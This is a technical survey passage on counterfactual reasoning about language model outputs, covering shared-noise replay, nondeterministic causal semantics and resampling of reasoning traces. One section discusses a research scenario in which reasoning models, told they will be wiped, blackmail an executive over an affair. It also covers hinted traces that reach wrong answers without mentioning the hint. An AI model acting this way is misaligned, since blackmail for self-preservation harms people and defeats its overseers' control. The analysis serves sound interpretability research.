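Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model is right with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.6. With separate noise, the difference between their scores has variance 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, so their scores differ in only 10 per cent of runs and the variance is 0.09. Sharing noise therefore gives the same precision with a fifth as many samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that for one-token answers like these, it would be simpler to read the exact probabilities from the network.

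Sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Comparing the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama on college computer science, with an error of about 0.034, took 40 per cent fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75 per cent for very similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. The models must also have the same vocabulary, because each noise value belongs to a particular token.

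Sharing noise can't change the average difference in accuracy, but it can change how often one model's answer beats the other's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers to 500 user questions from six versions of Llama. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter version and a compressed 8-bit copy of it tied for first place, with average win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared noise, their answers tied more often and their win rates fell to 0.367 and 0.356, which put the original alone in first place.

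They also construct a case in which the order changes completely. Three models answer two questions, each with one preferred answer:

| Model | Chance of preferred answer, question 1 | Question 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| Second | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

The first model ranks last with separate noise but first with shared noise. The shared-noise ranking seems better because it matches the models' average chances of giving the preferred answer, which are 0.70, 0.69 and 0.695. However, real users comparing two chatbots see answers generated with separate noise, so the usual win rate is still the right way to predict their choices.

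### Replaying the noise of human writing

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) applies hindsight sampling to text written by students rather than by a language model. The goal is to show students a better version of their own work that still resembles the original. The system recovers the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to generate the new version.

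They alter the method in two ways. The first is a shortcut that draws the noise of the student's token so that its logit and noise always sum to more than the largest logit. This makes the right token win, but it doesn't sample from the exact posterior. In the colour example, the winning sum should fall below the largest logit in 22 per cent of draws, but the shortcut never produces such draws.

The second change multiplies the recovered noise by a number β, which controls how closely the new text follows the old. Multiplying the noise by β selects the same token as dividing the logits by β, so the replay effectively runs at temperature β. McNichols and colleagues recovered the noise at temperature 1 and replayed it with β = 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. Their rewrites therefore show the combined effect of a new prompt and a much lower temperature.

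The system was tested on summaries by schoolchildren and essays by university students learning English. Llama-3.1-8B was trained to write at a requested score, and its results with the replayed noise were compared with its results without it. Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. Validity is the agreement between the requested score and the score from an automatic marker, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

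| Version | Similarity, summaries | Validity, summaries | Similarity, essays | Validity, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without replay | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| With replay | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Replay made the rewrites more similar to the originals, but it reduced validity slightly for the summaries and by a third for the essays. With less training, replay gave a similarity of 0.795 on the summaries and a validity of about zero, so the system was largely copying. Four teachers compared the replayed summaries with those from a prompt that asked for minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they found the replayed version closer to the original 62 per cent of the time, but they didn't rate it as more useful overall.

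The recovered noise clearly carries information about the original text, but the rewrite isn't necessarily what the student would have written, because students plan and revise and don't draw tokens from Llama's distribution. McNichols and colleagues make the same point and call their results counterfactuals under a proxy model.

### When the same token means something else

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* objects that token-level replay favors the observed token regardless of what that token means in the new context. The observed token is always at least as likely under replay as under fresh sampling.

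In the paper's example, a language model plays an adventure game and chooses actions by number. It meets a bear and picks 2, which means hiding. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and 2 means facing the lion, while 1 and 3 are cautious actions. Suppose the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with the bear and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 with the lion. The probability of 2 grows by the largest factor, so stability requires the replay to give 2 again, and an agent that hid from the bear is certain to face the lion.

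The proposed remedy adds a variable Y for the meaning of the action, here "cautious" or "courageous". It then takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed value of Y, without using the token.
2. Apply that noise in the new scene to get a distribution for the new value of Y.
3. Choose an action that fits the new value, in proportion to the language model's own probabilities.

Caution, which means hiding or running away, has a total probability of 0.6 with the bear and 0.5 with the lion. If a stable sampler had drawn Y directly, an agent that was cautious with the bear would be cautious with the lion with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The third step divides that probability between the two cautious actions in the ratio 0.3 to 0.2, so the agent now picks 1 half the time, picks 3 a third of the time, and faces the lion only a sixth of the time.

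The paper's equations don't quite achieve this. They compute the label Y from the scene, the action and some extra noise, and sample the action again in the new scene. If the label is a fixed function of the scene and the action, as in the paper's game experiments, the extra noise has no effect and observing the label changes nothing. The method works only if the noise selects the label first and the action follows from the label, which is presumably how the experiments ran.

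The two main tests used generated text. In one, GPT2-XL continued 250 short biographies before and after the gender steering that Ravfogel and colleagues had studied, and Y was the person's profession. In the other, the researchers replaced the last token of a Reddit comment, and Y was the emotion in the continuation. The table shows how often the most likely label changed.

| Test | Token-level replay | Replay of the label |
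|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT2-XL | 40% | 4% |
| Emotion, GPT2-XL | 32% | 2% |
| Emotion, Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 5% |

These labels came from classifiers trained on human annotations. The gap was smaller when another language model generated the categories. On the emotion test with Llama, 67 per cent of labels changed under token-level replay and 41 per cent under the new method.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the new method uses the original label to choose the text, and the test then checks whether the label is the same. The token-level method never receives the label. Preserving the profession can also defeat the purpose of the replay, because if gender steering does turn journalists into attorneys, an auditor needs to see that change.

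Despite its name, the method provides only part of an abstraction in the technical sense. The labelling rule serves as τ, since it translates a scene and an action into a high-level value. But there is no independent high-level model to test, because the label probabilities come from running the language model in each new scene. The method also fails Beckers and Halpern's run-by-run condition, which requires that replaying the tokens and then labelling the result give the same answer as replaying the label. In the lion example, replaying the tokens always gives courage, while replaying the label usually gives caution. The paper does prove that, averaged over the label's noise, the method's counterfactual actions have the same probabilities as ordinary samples in the new scene.

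## Treating each token as random without hidden noise

Every kind of replay needs a value for the sampler's noise, which the program has stored or a researcher has inferred from the text. Beckers argues that a language model, understood as its makers intend, contains no such noise. The network computes a distribution for the next token, and the token is a random variable with that distribution. A causal model of text generation should therefore have random mechanisms and no hidden variable that settles each draw. If so, a researcher can find out what a language model might have written in reply to a different prompt by running it on that prompt, without replaying anything.

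### Literal and idealised readings

What Beckers calls the literal reading takes the causal model to describe the computer as it is. Computers are deterministic, so the sampler gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, whose seed may come from the clock, the processor time or a line in the source code. A literal causal model has to include the generator and the source of its seed. The idealised reading leaves them out and treats the sampler's draws as truly random.

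Beckers supports the idealised reading with an example. Suppose the sampler takes its seed from the time the program runs, and a user sends a prompt on Tuesday. We can ask what the most likely output would have been for a different prompt, and what it would have been for that different prompt if the day had been Wednesday. On the literal reading, these questions have entirely different answers, although the day is irrelevant to what anyone wants to know. Beckers points out that computer scientists usually take the idealised reading too, interpreting probabilistic programs by the distributions they define rather than by how a machine produces the draws.

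The example is convincing for questions about how a language model behaves in general, but less so for questions about one recorded run. An engineer who wants to know whether a different instruction would have prevented a harmful answer in that run may well want to keep the run's random seed.

On this account, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues take a position between the two readings. They include the sampler in the causal model, as the literal reading requires, but they also assume that replacing it with a Gumbel-max sampler leaves the language model the same. This replacement isn't always necessary. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library that many language models run on, already implements Gumbel-max sampling. For a system that uses it, the Gumbel-max model is literal except that it idealises the random number generator.

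### The rule for counterfactuals

The general theory comes from Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. In its probabilistic form, the mechanisms are Markov kernels. As the coin machine showed, these tables of probabilities can't answer counterfactual questions by themselves, so Beckers adds a rule. After an intervention, the variables that somebody has set take their new values, and the others follow in causal order:

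- If all of a variable's direct causes have the same values as in the actual run, the variable keeps its actual value.
- Otherwise it gets a fresh draw from its ordinary distribution, given the new values of its direct causes.

The idea behind the rule is that a run shows only how each mechanism responded to the causes it actually had. Beckers illustrates this with a patient whose illness is fatal without treatment and who may or may not recover with it. She receives no treatment and dies. In a deterministic causal model, the hidden variables determine whether treatment would have saved her. In Beckers's model, her death is no evidence about how treatment would have worked, so her chance of recovery with treatment is the same as any treated patient's.

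Pearl's approach would add a hidden variable that determines the outcome. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that a suitable variable doesn't always exist, even in a deterministic world. Suppose a system has 100 indivisible states, and the state determines an outcome Y. A simpler model records only whether the system is in state 7, so Y is random when the system is in any other state. We could try to make Y deterministic again by adding a variable W for the missing detail. But the variables of a causal model must be able to take their values in any combination, so W would need several possible values even when the system is in state 7. Those values would divide state 7, which we assumed was indivisible.

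This is a good argument against assuming hidden variables everywhere, but it doesn't apply to language models. Their samplers have an extra variable, a number in the computer's memory, which can take any value regardless of the next-token distribution. The only argument for leaving it out is that it is an implementation detail.

Beckers also proves that the rule is equivalent to a particular model with noise, at least for questions about a single alternative. In this model, a variable has a separate, independent noise source for every combination of values of its direct causes. For a language model, this is like having a different die for every text that could come before the next token. The actual run throws one die at each step, and a changed text requires different dice, whose results are independent of the first throws. Beckers regards the unused dice as artefacts of the mathematics,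 but the equivalence clarifies the disagreement with Chatzi and colleagues, whose sampler uses the same noise at a given step whatever the text is.

### Why a new run is enough

Beckers gives the name "simple semantics" to the view that counterfactual outputs have the same distribution as ordinary outputs for the new prompt. If x and y are the actual prompt and output, and x* and y* the counterfactual ones, it states that

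P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

The right-hand side does not depend on the actual output y. At temperature 0 the equation is uncontroversial, because the output is a function of the prompt. Beckers proves it for positive temperatures as well. Let the prompt occupy the first m positions, and let t*_i be the token at position i of the counterfactual text.

1. The ordinary probability of the new output is the product of P(t*_i | t*_1, …, t*_{i−1}) over all positions i after the prompt.
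2. The direct causes of each generated token are all the tokens before it, including the whole prompt.
3. The new prompt differs from the old one somewhere, so every generated token has at least one direct cause with a changed value.
4. By the rule, every generated token gets a fresh draw from its ordinary distribution.
5. The counterfactual probability is therefore the same product as in the first step.

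The third step would fail if tokens depended only on recent text. A language model in which each token depends only on the one directly before it might answer a prompt with "blue like the sea", then begin its answer to a changed prompt with "purple like". The next token depends only on "like", the same word in the same position, so by the rule it must be "the", and the one after that must be "sea". A new run could have continued differently. Beckers notes that the result fails for the same reason in Markov decision processes, which are models of sequential choice where each state depends only on the state and action before it. Oberst and Sontag developed the Gumbel-max method for these models.

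The theorem also needs a small restriction, since its proof covers only new prompts that differ from the old one within the old one's length. Suppose instead that the new prompt is the old prompt followed by the first sentence of the actual answer, "My favourite colour is blue". In Beckers's equations, a token depends on the text before it but not on where the prompt ended. The next token's direct causes therefore all have their actual values, and the rule reproduces the original sentence about the sea. A new run might produce a different sentence, as it did in the illustration by Chatzi and colleagues.

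If Alice flips a coin and it lands heads, Fausto Barbero's rival theory doesn't imply that it would have landed heads if she had flipped it, because setting a variable to the value it already had leaves the values of all downstream variables undetermined again. Beckers objects that this describes a second flip rather than the actual one. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), which builds on Barbero's theory, suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to those of the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis evaluated a counterfactual in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one.

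Anyone with access to a chatbot can use the simple semantics, whereas replay needs the sampler's code, or at least the token probabilities, which companies often keep private. The user sends the new prompt many times and counts the answers. This works well when there are few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test. For long texts, almost every sample will be different, so counting won't give a useful estimate of any one text's probability.

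Beckers also suggests using the simple semantics to test whether language models can predict their own behaviour. A researcher asks the model how it would have answered a different prompt, then runs that prompt and compares the results. Earlier tests of this kind were sound only for deterministic models.

### Selection functions

Sometimes a researcher wants a counterfactual text that stays close to the original, and a fresh draw ignores this wish. Beckers's solution is a selection function, which lists the values that a variable may take in the counterfactual run. The list can depend on the variable's actual value and on the old and new values of its direct causes. It must include the actual value, and if the direct causes haven't changed, it includes nothing else. One then removes all other values from the ordinary distribution and rescales the rest. If S is the list and a* stands for the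 new values of the direct causes, each value y* in S has probability

P_S(y* | a*) = P(y* | a*) / Σ_{y′ in S} P(y′ | a*)

A list of all possible values gives back the simple semantics. To enforce counterfactual stability, the list contains the actual token and every token whose probability has grown by a larger factor. Suppose the model answered "blue" in the colour example, and a changed prompt raises the logit of "purple" from 1 to 2. The probabilities of the counterfactual answer are then as follows:

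| Method | "blue" | "purple" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Stable selection function | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max, noise inferred from "blue" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

The selection function and Gumbel-max both rule out "green", but Gumbel-max also favours "blue" over "purple". Beckers objects to this kind of extra preference. Many deterministic models satisfy stability but differ in everything else, and he sees no good reason to prefer the one with Gumbel noise.

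His main evidence is an example from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti. A variable X affects a variable Y, and both can be 0, 1 or 2. In the actual run, X was 0 and Y was 1. Each cell lists the probabilities of Y = 0, Y = 1 and Y = 2, in that order.

| Value of X | Ordinary probabilities | Gumbel-max counterfactual | Nondeterministic counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
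| 1 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.35, 0, 0.65 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The two methods differ only for X = 1, where Gumbel-max gives 0.35 and 0.65 and the nondeterministic model gives 0.4 and 0.6. Stability can't explain the difference, because it permits all three values of Y here. Beckers concludes that Gumbel-max adds a bias towards 2 and away from 0 that the actual observation doesn't support.

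Someone who believes in the noise can explain the bias. Since Y was 1, the noise for 0 and the noise for 2 must both have been small enough for 1 to be chosen. This makes large differences between them less likely, so 2, which has the higher probability, is chosen over 0 more often than usual. The bias cancels out over many runs. If Y had been 0, Gumbel-max would give 0 again with probability 0.87, and if Y had been 2, it would never give 0. Weighted by how often each actual value of Y occurs, the probabilities of getting 0 average to the ordinary probability of 0.4.

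The stable selection function lacks this property. For X = 1, it gives Y = 0 a probability of 0.4 if the actual value was 0 or 1, and zero if it was 2. The actual value is 0 or 1 with probability 0.7, so the average is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, but Y = 0 occurs in 40 per cent of ordinary runs with X = 1. A researcher who used these counterfactuals to estimate an average effect would get the wrong answer. Selection functions can therefore enforce stability without noise, but they don't preserve each outcome's distribution as a shared-noise coupling does.

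Closeness isn't always desirable, and Chatzi and colleagues accept that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. Someone may instead want to find a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer. For this purpose, Beckers proposes listing outputs that differ from the original output by more than the two prompts differ, and that are at least as probable under the new prompt as the original output was under the old one. This list leaves out the actual output, so it doesn't strictly meet his own definition. He hasn't yet tested the idea.

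### The case for keeping shared noise

Defenders of explicit noise can reply that they use it as a tool as well as to define what a counterfactual means, and a tool doesn't have to match the intended reading of a language model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe an evaluator who compares two language models without knowing that they are identical. The models always give the same answer if they share noise, but with separate noise they often give different answers, and the evaluator may need many samples to conclude that they are equally accurate.

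Under the simple semantics, the second model's answer is a fresh draw, so it has no correlation with the first model's answer to the same question, and the saving in samples disappears. The student rewrites by McNichols and colleagues also require a link between the two texts.

Beckers concedes most of this. He accepts that Gumbel-based counterfactuals make comparisons between language models more efficient, and says that the two approaches aren't rivals. In his view, replay answers the narrower question of what the output might have been if the prompt had been different and the output had stayed close to the original. He adds that the comparisons by Corvelo Benz and colleagues all involve questions with few possible answers, for which repeated sampling is feasible. That is true of their multiple-choice tests, but not of the 500 open-ended user questions or of another test in which the models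 wrote programs.

### Activations and abstraction

Beckers's paper on language models deals only with changes to the prompt. He leaves changes to the weights for later work and doesn't consider interventions on activations. The general rule suggests that if the next-token distribution is a direct cause of the token, any intervention that changes the distribution even slightly, including one on weights or activations, leads to a fresh draw.

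Suppose an intervention on the network raises the probability of "blue" from 0.665 to 0.666 and lowers the others in proportion. If the actual answer was "blue", the rule gives a different colour a third of the time, while Gumbel-max replay always gives "blue". The test that Ravfogel and colleagues used to find side effects would not work under this rule, because an edit to the weights that slightly shifted every distribution would cause all 500 of their continuations to be redrawn. A researcher would have to compare distributions instead.

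*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* doesn't define abstraction either. Beckers considers letting a nondeterministic high-level model inherit its counterfactuals from a deterministic low-level one, but sets the idea aside for three reasons. A suitable deterministic model may not exist. Many useful concepts, such as "inflation" or "civil war", have no agreed translation into more detailed terms. And a high-level intervention usually corresponds to many low-level ones, so the theory would need probabilities for the different ways of carrying it out.

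*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) defines causal abstraction for models with random mechanisms. It groups low-level variables into clusters, one for each high-level variable, and requires each high-level mechanism to match the mechanisms of its cluster after translation by τ. This requirement resembles Lorenz and Tull's consistency rule, applied to one mechanism at a time.

Combining this definition with Beckers's rule can make the two levels disagree about a counterfactual even when their mechanisms match. Suppose a language model answers "Heads" or "Tails" with equal probability to both "flip a coin" and "toss a coin". In the high-level model, both prompts translate to "fair coin", and the face is heads or tails with equal probability, so the mechanisms match exactly. Suppose the model answered "Heads" to "flip a coin", and we ask what it would have answered to "toss a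 coin". Changing the prompt causes a fresh draw at the low level, so the answer would be "Tails" half the time, but the coin still lands heads at the high level because its input is still "fair coin".

The same mismatch can arise whenever τ translates two different prompts the same way, as any useful summary of prompts will. Shared noise avoids it in this example, because the two prompts have the same distribution, so the same noise gives the same token. One could change Beckers's rule so that a token keeps its value whenever its distribution stays the same, but then a new run would no longer be enough to answer the question about "toss a coin".

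## Explaining whole sampled generations

Replay and fresh draws both follow a text token by token, which is too fine a scale for the longest texts that language models produce. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The traces studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Someone asking why such a model gave its answer wants to know which ideas in the trace mattered, and the next run may word the same ideas differently or leave them out.

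In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue that researchers should explain how a model's distribution over traces leads to decisions, rather than explain a single trace. Nobody can write this distribution down, but researchers can sample from it by keeping a trace up to some sentence, deleting the rest and letting the model continue many times. Each continuation gets fresh random draws, as under Beckers's rule for nondeterministic models. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues had already done this token by token in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They found "forking tokens", some of them punctuation marks, where a different draw led to a very different outcome.

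### Measuring the effect of a sentence

An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the trace just before and just after it and force the model to answer each time. This underrates early sentences if the answer depends on a later step that the model hasn't yet written. Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish instead. For a sentence S, they generate 100 rollouts that keep S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence T in its place. If A is the final answer with S and A′ the answer without it, then

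importance(S) = KL( p(A′ | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) )

The condition on T excludes rollouts in which the model only paraphrased S. On hard mathematics problems, planning and backtracking sentences scored highest by this measure, whereas calculations had scored highest when the model was forced to answer. The two results are compatible because the model will usually redo a deleted calculation once a plan is in place.

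The model can also reintroduce a deleted idea several sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore define a sentence's resilience as the number of times they have to resample before its idea stops reappearing. Their stricter importance measure uses only rollouts in which nothing similar to S appears after the cut.

That restriction can distort the result. Suppose a researcher deletes a sentence that has no effect on the blackmail rate. Of 100 new rollouts, 50 take a threatening route, which always ends in blackmail, and 50 take a conciliatory route, which never does. The deleted idea reappears in 45 of the threatening rollouts and in none of the conciliatory ones. If the researcher discards those 45, only 5 of the remaining 55 rollouts end in blackmail, and the rate appears to fall from 50 to 9 per cent. Resampling only from the point where the idea reappeared would keep the threatening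 route, and the rate would stay at 50 per cent. The formula for the stricter measure describes discarding rollouts, while the algorithm for resilience uses this kind of resampling.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

The main case study in *Thought Branches* is a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. It learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe it. Macar and colleagues ran four reasoning models at temperature 0.7, collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each model, and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

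Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" mattered very little. They disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, fewer rounds than any other kind of sentence took, and their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. A KL divergence of 0.003 nats limits the total variation distance to about 0.04, so deleting such a sentence moved at most about 4 per cent of the probability from some outcomes to others. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher.

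The figures are suspiciously low, because two samples of 100 from the same evenly split distribution give an estimated KL divergence of about 0.01 on average, purely by chance. Values well below that suggest that the outcome was nearly certain at most of these points, or that the calculation smoothed the counts. If almost every rollout ends in blackmail whatever the text contains, no sentence can score highly. Plans scored higher in the same traces, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. However, plans also tend to reappear before blackmail, so discarding the rollouts where they reappeared may have inflated their scores. In a separate test, inserting extra sentences about survival barely changed the blackmail rate, which supports the main result.

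Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out another limit of such results in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. A strong model that evaluates a logical expression may reach the right answer from any point in its trace. Each step then has no measurable effect, even if the answer logically depends on it, because the model can always redo the work. Similarly, the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt after the sentences about survival are removed. Macar and colleagues call their result suggestive rather than definitive, because a goal could act inside the network without appearing in the text.

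### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Researchers often test a trace by writing a sentence of their own into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also inserted sentences from other models and from the same model's other runs. The table shows the effects on the text just after the insertion, in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing.

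| Source of the sentence | No effect, blackmail | Change of plan, blackmail | No effect, whistleblowing | Change of plan, whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The final decisions differed much more. Sentences from the first three sources hardly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while resampled sentences cut them by up to 100 per cent. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, so the model must often have returned to its original plan later. Differences in content may explain part of the gap, because a doubt that the model produces in context can be more specific than a stock phrase such as "But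 I'm not sure".

Text from outside sometimes has a stronger effect. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers put hints into the traces of three reasoning models, generated 100 responses per query and condition, and counted how often an expected element still appeared in the answer. They concluded that traces do shape outputs. A hint about what to leave out probably affects the answer more than a vague expression of doubt does.

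### Transplanting a hinted trace

Another experiment examined influences that the trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed the first sentence of this trace after the same question without the hint, generated 100 rollouts, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

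The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices throughout the trace. One may be whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted traces.

However, each trace was selected because it ended in the hinted answer. A trace from an unhinted run that reached the same wrong answer would presumably also pull the model towards that answer, more strongly with each sentence. The rising curves show that the text influences the model's answer, but measuring how much of that influence comes from the hint would require transplanting unhinted traces with the same answer for comparison.

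### From measured effects to a test of abstraction

Testing a causal abstraction requires a high-level model that predicts the result of an edit. These measures lack one and only compare a language model with itself before and after the edit. For the blackmail scenario, the high-level model could have four yes-or-no variables: whether the trace expresses a wish to survive, whether it identifies leverage over the executive, whether it contains a plan to threaten him, and whether the language model sends the threat. Leverage could affect the plan, and the plan could affect the threat, while the wish to survive affects no other variable.

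τ would map a complete trace to the four values. Macar and colleagues already have most of what this requires, since they use a language model to label sentences by type. The researcher would also have to list the allowed edits and use ω to pair each with a high-level intervention. Lorenz and Tull's consistency rule then requires the distribution of traces after each edit, once translated by τ, to match the high-level prediction.

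Suppose the high-level model gives the threat a probability of 0.9 with a plan and 0.1 without one. If preventing the plan lowers the real rate from 0.9 to 0.4, the plan clearly affects the threat, but the model's prediction of 0.1 is wrong. The model correctly predicts that self-preservation sentences have almost no effect, but so do many other models.

Handwritten and resampled edits both set "the trace expresses doubt" to yes, so ω maps them to the same high-level intervention. But they lead to different decisions, so no single high-level distribution can match both. Total cholesterol failed as a variable for the same reason. A researcher can either allow only resampled edits or average over the ways of expressing doubt, weighting each by its probability, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern suggest for heating a room. Resampling provides these weights automatically.

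*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), a study of game-playing, comes closer to a full test. It turns each trace into a tree of moves and replies. The language models' choices fitted a high-level model that uses only the values of the immediate moves, not anything deeper in the tree. If that model is correct, deleting the deeper analysis should not change the choices. The researchers removed paragraphs from the traces and reran three language models on what was left. Once the paragraphs about immediate moves were in place, adding the deeper ones reduced the share of changed decisions by at most 2.1 percentage points.

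### Interchange interventions with a random source

In an interchange intervention, the inserted value is unique if the source is a prompt alone. After the first sampled token, it depends on what the sampler drew, so "the value on the source input" can mean at least three things:

- the value in one particular source run, with that run's noise held fixed
- the average value over many source runs
- a random value that has the same distribution as in the source runs

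A two-step example shows the difference. The source prompt asks for a colour, and the network gives "blue" and "purple" a probability of 1/2 each. At the second step, an activation a is 1 if the first token was "blue" and −1 if it was "purple". The network then names something that the colour brings to mind, with logits of 2a for "sea", −2a for "lavender" and 0 for "home". In the base run the first token was "green", and the researcher overwrites a before the second token. At T = 1 the results are as follows:

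| Value inserted into the base run | "sea" | "lavender" | "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a source run that drew "blue" (a = 1) | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| From a source run that drew "purple" (a = −1) | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Average over source runs (a = 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Random, with the source distribution | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The average is the least useful of the three. No source run has a = 0, so τ does not map that value to a colour and the high-level model makes no prediction. Averaging the results of many separate swaps, rather than the activations, gives the last row of the table.

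The random value has a high-level counterpart, a colour drawn at random, but it is a weak test. A high-level model that wrongly paired "blue" with "lavender" and "purple" with "sea" would predict exactly the same last row, though it would fail on the first two rows.

Fixing the source run is therefore the best choice, provided that the researcher repeats the swap with many source runs and compares each result with its own prediction. This doesn't require a theory of the sampler, because the noise affects the activations only through the tokens it selects. The researcher can store the source text and run the network on it again to recover the activations. If the researcher swaps activations at two positions, both must come from the same source run. Otherwise, the state that followed "blue" could end up next to one that only ever follows "purple".

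Some reasoning models pass continuous vectors from step to step instead of text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes these reasoning models with a causal model that has a noise term at every step. The vectors need to be stored because there is no text from which to recompute them.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two language models generate step-by-step solutions to school arithmetic problems and stored the activations at every token. They then swapped the activations from one token, at one layer, into a run on the same problem in which the model was told to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7 per cent of the problems when it answered directly without a swap, but at least one swap led to the right answer for 99.5 per cent of the problems.

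That last figure is generous, because each problem allows a swap for every token at about half of the layers, and only one has to succeed. Individual swaps typically succeeded between 18 and 33 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. When random vectors of the same size replaced the activations used in successful swaps, 20.7 per cent of those swaps still worked, so most successes depended on the content of the activations.

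Swaps from correct solutions succeeded more often than swaps from incorrect ones. But the correct and incorrect solutions came from different problems, and the problems with incorrect solutions were probably harder. Sampling several solutions to the same problem would show how much a swap's success depends on which solution is sampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) adds another useful comparison, a swap from the trace of a different, randomly chosen question.

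### How errors grow with length

Suppose the high-level model also generates text, for instance because it is a simplified copy of the network. Let P be the network's distribution over texts of n tokens and Q the high-level model's. Each gives a text a probability equal to the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between P and Q is a sum with one term per token. Averaging this sum over texts drawn from P gives

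KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[ KL( P(next token | text before t) ‖ Q(next token | text before t) ) ]

where E is the average over texts from P. An average error of 0.01 nats per token therefore becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens, and 42 nats over a trace of 4,208 tokens.

As an example of a 5-nat error, suppose the network chooses between two words with equal probability at every step, while the high-level model gives them probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. The error is about 0.01 nats per step, or 5 nats over 500 words. Someone who saw one word could correctly guess whether the network or the high-level model had produced it 54 per cent of the time. Someone who saw all 500 could count how often each word occurred and guess correctly about 94 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.88.

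The total variation distance between whole texts also has a simple upper limit, which is the sum of the average distances at each token. To derive it, we replace the network's mechanism with the high-level model's one token at a time, beginning with the last. Each replacement moves the distribution by at most the average total variation distance at that token, so the limit follows from the triangle inequality. An error of 0.001 per token therefore limits the distance to 0.5 over 500 tokens. If the error never exceeds 0.001 after any text, a coupling of the two models keeps their texts identical with probability at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, which lowers the limit to 0.39. In the two-word example the sum is 35, which is no help because the distance can't exceed 1.

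Researchers can estimate the KL sum without resampling. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) run the network on a finished response after each of two prompts and compare the next-token distributions at every position. They use this method because sampled responses vary too much to compare directly. They report averages per token, so multiplying by the response's length gives an approximate divergence between whole responses. It is approximate because half of their responses come from the wrong prompt for this formula and they compare only the most likely tokens.

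### What τ hides

An explanation in terms of a few variables doesn't have to reproduce the text, so what counts is the divergence after translation. The earlier split between answer tokens and the rest of the vocabulary also works here, with one group for each value that τ can return:

KL(P‖Q) = KL( τ(P) ‖ τ(Q) ) + average KL within the groups

The average weights each group by its probability under P. Since this average can't be negative, applying τ can reduce the divergence but never increase it. A high-level model may diverge from the network by 5 nats over whole traces and still match its answers exactly.

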